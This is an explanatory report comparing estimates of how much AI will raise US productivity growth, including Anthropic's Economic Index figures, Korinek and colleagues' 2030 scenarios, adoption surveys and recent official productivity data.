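Aghion and Bunel (2024) applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or about 1.1 points of labor productivity growth. Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs (2023) estimated about 1.5 points a year for the ten years after widespread adoption.

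Korinek and colleagues group the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 2025 estimate with Goldman's, but Penn Wharton's published estimate was much smaller, with GDP about 1.5% higher by 2035. That is roughly 0.15 percentage points of added growth a year, close to Acemoglu's figure.

Company executives also expect a fairly small gain. In a Federal Reserve-backed survey described in TBPN Digest's *Fed research reveals 80% of firms report no AI productivity impact* (2026), they forecast 1.4% over three years, or just under half a percentage point a year.

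| Estimate | Points a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.1 | AI is worth using for under 5% of work |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | Gradual adoption |
| Executives' survey (2026) | 0.5 | Executives' own expectations, three years only |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2024) | 0.4–0.9 | Trial-sized gains, partial adoption |
| Anthropic, both corrections | 0.6–0.8 | Universal adoption, tasks hard to substitute |
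| OECD update (2025) | 0.4–1.3 | As in 2024, for highly exposed countries |
| Anthropic, adjusted for success | 1.0–1.2 | Universal adoption, gains estimated by Claude |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 1.1 | Acemoglu's formula with larger inputs |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | Ten years of widespread adoption |
| Anthropic, unadjusted | 1.8 | Universal adoption, every attempt succeeds |

In November, Anthropic placed its estimate toward the upper end of the published range. The success-adjusted figures are nearer the middle but still above the OECD's original range. The figures with both corrections fall within that OECD range.

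This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates rest on different assumptions. Anthropic combines very large time savings with universal adoption and a narrow set of tasks, while the OECD's economists combine smaller savings with partial adoption and a wider set. Although both arrive at about one percentage point, their forecasts may differ widely if AI improves or spreads faster.

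Anthropic's estimate is higher than Acemoglu's mainly because its gain on each task is larger. If the whole unadjusted estimate comes from fivefold speedups, the tasks involved account for about 11% of wages, a bit more than twice Acemoglu's 4.6%. The log gain of 1.61 on those tasks is six times Acemoglu's 27%, and still four times as large after the Claude.ai deduction for failures. Measuring time savings better would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than measuring better how many tasks AI can do.

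### How widely people use AI

AI use is rising quickly but is still far from the universal adoption that Anthropic assumes within ten years. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a tracker by Alex Bick and colleagues, which found that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Another survey by Jon Hartley and colleagues found a smaller rise, from roughly 30% to 36%, over about the same period.

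These figures count anyone who uses AI at all. Bick found that only about 13% of working-age adults use it every day. The growth estimate needs a stricter measure, the share of cases in which people doing a task use AI for it. A lawyer who uses Claude for one contract in ten counts as a user in a survey but provides only a tenth of the gain Anthropic assumes for contract review.

Surveys of companies have the same problem. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau data showing that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms are more likely to use it. In the survey that TBPN Digest describes, 70% of firms used AI, but 80% reported no effect on productivity, and executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The gap between 18% and 70% shows how much the results depend on which firms a survey reaches and what it counts as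 use.

Korinek and colleagues conclude that in mid-2026, people used AI on about 10% of the occasions when it could have helped. This is a judgment based on the Census data, not a direct measurement. If adoption rose steadily from there to 100% in late 2035, it would pass 44% at the start of 2030.

Whether that is realistic depends on which precedent one trusts. In July, Fortune (2026) reported a view from the St. Louis Fed that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread. At that pace, the API estimate of 1.0 points a year would fall to between 0.3 and 0.5.

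Appel and colleagues give some evidence for faster adoption. Between August and November 2025, Claude use per person became more even across US states. If that continued, use per person would be equal across states in two to five years, about ten times as fast as important technologies spread in the 20th century. But the calculation uses only three months of data, and use could be equal across states and still be low.

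Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects AI to improve very fast but to spread more slowly than people think, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

#### What Anthropic's own survey adds

The survey in the June 2026 Economic Index can't test the adoption assumption, because everyone in it already uses Claude. Anthropic linked the answers to usage records and left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period. About 30% of the respondents work in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

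The survey is useful for checking which tasks the estimate leaves out. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's usage data suggest for their occupations. Nearly six in ten expected that share to grow within a year, and over a third thought AI would then be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks. This supports the view that the January estimate counts too few tasks, though the respondents are regular users and probably work in jobs where AI is unusually helpful.

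Of the respondents, 86% said AI had increased their speed and 82% said it had increased the scope of their work. They evidently spent some of the time they saved on work they would not otherwise have done, which may be worth less per hour than the work AI sped up.

### What the official figures show

US productivity growth has been strong lately. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour outside farming was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It rose from the previous quarter at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020.

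In a Financial Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He argues that because the government revised job growth down sharply while output stayed strong, the economy was producing more with less labor than previously thought. He thinks AI is already part of the reason.

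AI raising productivity would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. For example, companies may temporarily be getting more from existing staff because they are reluctant to hire. Luck, in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, cites a San Francisco Fed measure of TFP that removes the effect of working people and equipment harder. That measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by about 2.5%.

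In Anthropic's method, 60% of any gain in labor productivity comes from TFP, so a boom driven by AI should appear in both measures. One year of near-zero TFP growth therefore makes it harder to attribute the recent growth in labor productivity to AI. It does not rule out an AI effect, since TFP is hard to measure over short periods and other things could have pulled it down.

Another possible cause is investment in better equipment, which Fortune (2026) discussed in May. Spending on AI could raise measured labor productivity even if AI software had done little yet to improve how people work.

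Data on individual industries give only limited support to the AI explanation. In the Kansas City Fed bulletin *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that a few industries account for most of the pickup since late 2022. Industries that use more AI did have faster productivity growth. In the bulletin's charts, AI adoption accounts for about 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to national growth has changed since the 2010s. Industries that adopt AI early, such as software, may also have been growing faster for other reasons.

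#### Why an AI effect would be hard to see

Even if AI is helping as much as Korinek and colleagues assume, the effect so far would be too small to detect. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks, that people used it 10% of the times they did those tasks, and that each use brought a log productivity gain of 0.30 to 0.45. Multiplying the three gives a gain in labor productivity of about 0.4% to 0.6% since 2024, or 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year.

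Ordinary revisions to the data are at least as large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1% (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*), then revised it to 2.4%. In March, it had raised its figure for average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% after lowering its count of hours worked. Anthropic's November note gave 1.8% for the same business cycle, so the baseline has risen by half a point in about a year.

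The choice of sector makes an even larger difference. Over the same four quarters, productivity rose by 5.0% at nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing.

Fortune also cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% in total. That is about twice what the inputs chosen by Korinek and colleagues imply, and about a tenth of the ten-year gain in the January estimate. The Fed estimate is consistent with generative AI being at an early stage of adoption, but also with its effects staying small.

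### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues separate several things that the January estimate combines or holds fixed. Their model has one input for the share of tasks AI can affect, one for how often people use it on those tasks, and one for the gain each time. Multiplying the three by the labor share gives a good approximation of the TFP gain:

TFP gain ≈ labor share × share of tasks affected × share of occasions AI is used × log gain

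In the middle scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%. The exact solution is lower, at 2.9%, because the model assumes that workers can't easily substitute one task for another.

The fourth input is the share of AI use that is automation, meaning AI does the task itself rather than helping a worker do it. Other inputs set how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers find jobs in other occupations. The table gives the main assumptions and results.

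| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of occasions people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Log gain (speedup) | 0.30 (1.35x) | 0.45 (1.6x) | 0.80 (2.2x) |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
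| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the model's GDP would grow by 2% a year and its unemployment rate would be 3.8%. Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is.

If the January gains arrive evenly from the start of 2026, output per hour would be 4% to 5% higher by 2030 than without AI, between the modest and substantial scenarios. On the same assumption, the November estimate would give about 7%, close to the substantial scenario.

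#### How the method differs from January's

The January estimate uses what people did with Claude in one week to project what would happen if everyone did the same. Korinek and colleagues instead choose values for 2030 and calculate the consequences. Their results therefore depend on judgment in place of the January estimate's measurements, but they can account for better models and partial adoption, which the January method leaves out.

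Automation makes a large difference to the results. In the model's substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3.1%. By the January method, that would raise labor productivity by about 5%, but GDP in the scenario rises by 8.3%. When AI takes over a task, capital does work that people used to do, so the economy needs more capital. The capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would be without AI, and the displaced workers can produce something else.

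Growth forecasts also depend on how quickly investors respond to AI. GDP in the substantial scenario would be 10.0% higher if capital adjusted fully to AI, as the January method assumes, but 6.4% higher if investors responded much more slowly than Korinek and colleagues expect. In the slower case, average wages would be lower than without AI.

Unlike the January estimate, the model also accounts for AI speeding up research. Even in the extreme scenario, this makes the economy's stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take time to accumulate. More than one outside reviewer thought this might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the model.

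The reviewers also disagreed about the range. Some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) raises a different objection, that the model calculates GDP without accounting for whether people can afford what the economy produces. If many workers lost their jobs, their lower spending could cause further losses. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge leaving out this effect. It hardly matters in the modest scenario but could substantially reduce the gains in the extreme one.

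#### Whether Anthropic has updated the January figure

Neither the June edition of the Economic Index nor the September paper recalculates the range of 1.0 to 1.2 points, but the paper suggests that Anthropic's economists now use much smaller gains per task. Korinek and colleagues set the current log gain at 0.30 to 0.45, based on field trials and companies at the frontier of AI use, and note that this is about a quarter of the 1.6 estimated from Claude conversations. Their range corresponds to a time saving of 26% to 36%, compared with 80% in November.

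This reduction is larger than the one for failures, which left a log gain of about 0.79 on the API for late-2025 models. Korinek and colleagues assume almost the same log gain, 0.80, for 2030 in their extreme scenario.

The January formula gives 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points a year when it uses Korinek and colleagues' inputs, which are AI affecting 14% of tasks, universal adoption over ten years, and a log gain of 0.30 to 0.45. They do not publish this figure, and they chose their inputs for a different purpose. But McCrory helped write all three documents, and the smaller gains fit the trial evidence better than the original ones.

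The public's expectations are also closer to the smaller gains. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, and the median respondent expected AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third in 2030. About 30% expected no time saving, and 49% expected AI to at least halve the time.

### Whether forecasters should lower their numbers

Anyone who used 1.8 points a year in a forecast should lower that figure. The true deduction for failures could be larger or smaller than Anthropic's, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

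Forecasts based on trials do not need the same adjustment, because trial results already include much of the time lost to failures. Acemoglu and the OECD's economists started from such results, so deducting Claude's failure rate from their estimates would count the same failures twice. The revision brings Anthropic's estimate closer to theirs but gives them no reason to change their own.

The opposite reading is that 1.0 is the least to expect over the next decade. The estimate is based on Sonnet 4.5, and newer models complete much longer tasks and probably succeed more often at the tasks in the January data.

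The main problem with this argument is that better models address only one kind of error in the estimate. The November figure was also supposed to be an approximate lower bound, but two months later Anthropic cut it by a third or more after measuring something it had left out, with no change in the models. The estimated time savings could fall in the same way. If gains were the size that Korinek and colleagues use, late-2025 usage would support only about half of the January estimate, even with universal adoption.

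One point a year is still plausible for the decade. At a log gain of 0.45 and with universal adoption, AI would have to affect 22% of the economy's work to add 1.0 points a year, compared with 14% in mid-2026. At a log gain of 0.30, it would have to affect 33%. Both shares are within the 20% to 50% range that Korinek and colleagues consider for 2030. With their inputs for that year and universal adoption, the January formula gives 0.6 points a year in the modest scenario, about 1.4 in the substantial one and 4.0 in the extreme one.

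Even a forecaster who accepts 1.0 as the average for the decade should not add a full point to growth in 2027. Adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up, so most of the gain would come later. In the scenarios, almost all the differences appear after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are growing, although Axios notes that other economic shocks could hide the early signs. For forecasts of the next two years, surveys of how often people use AI at work are probably a better guide than either of Anthropic's ten-year averages.
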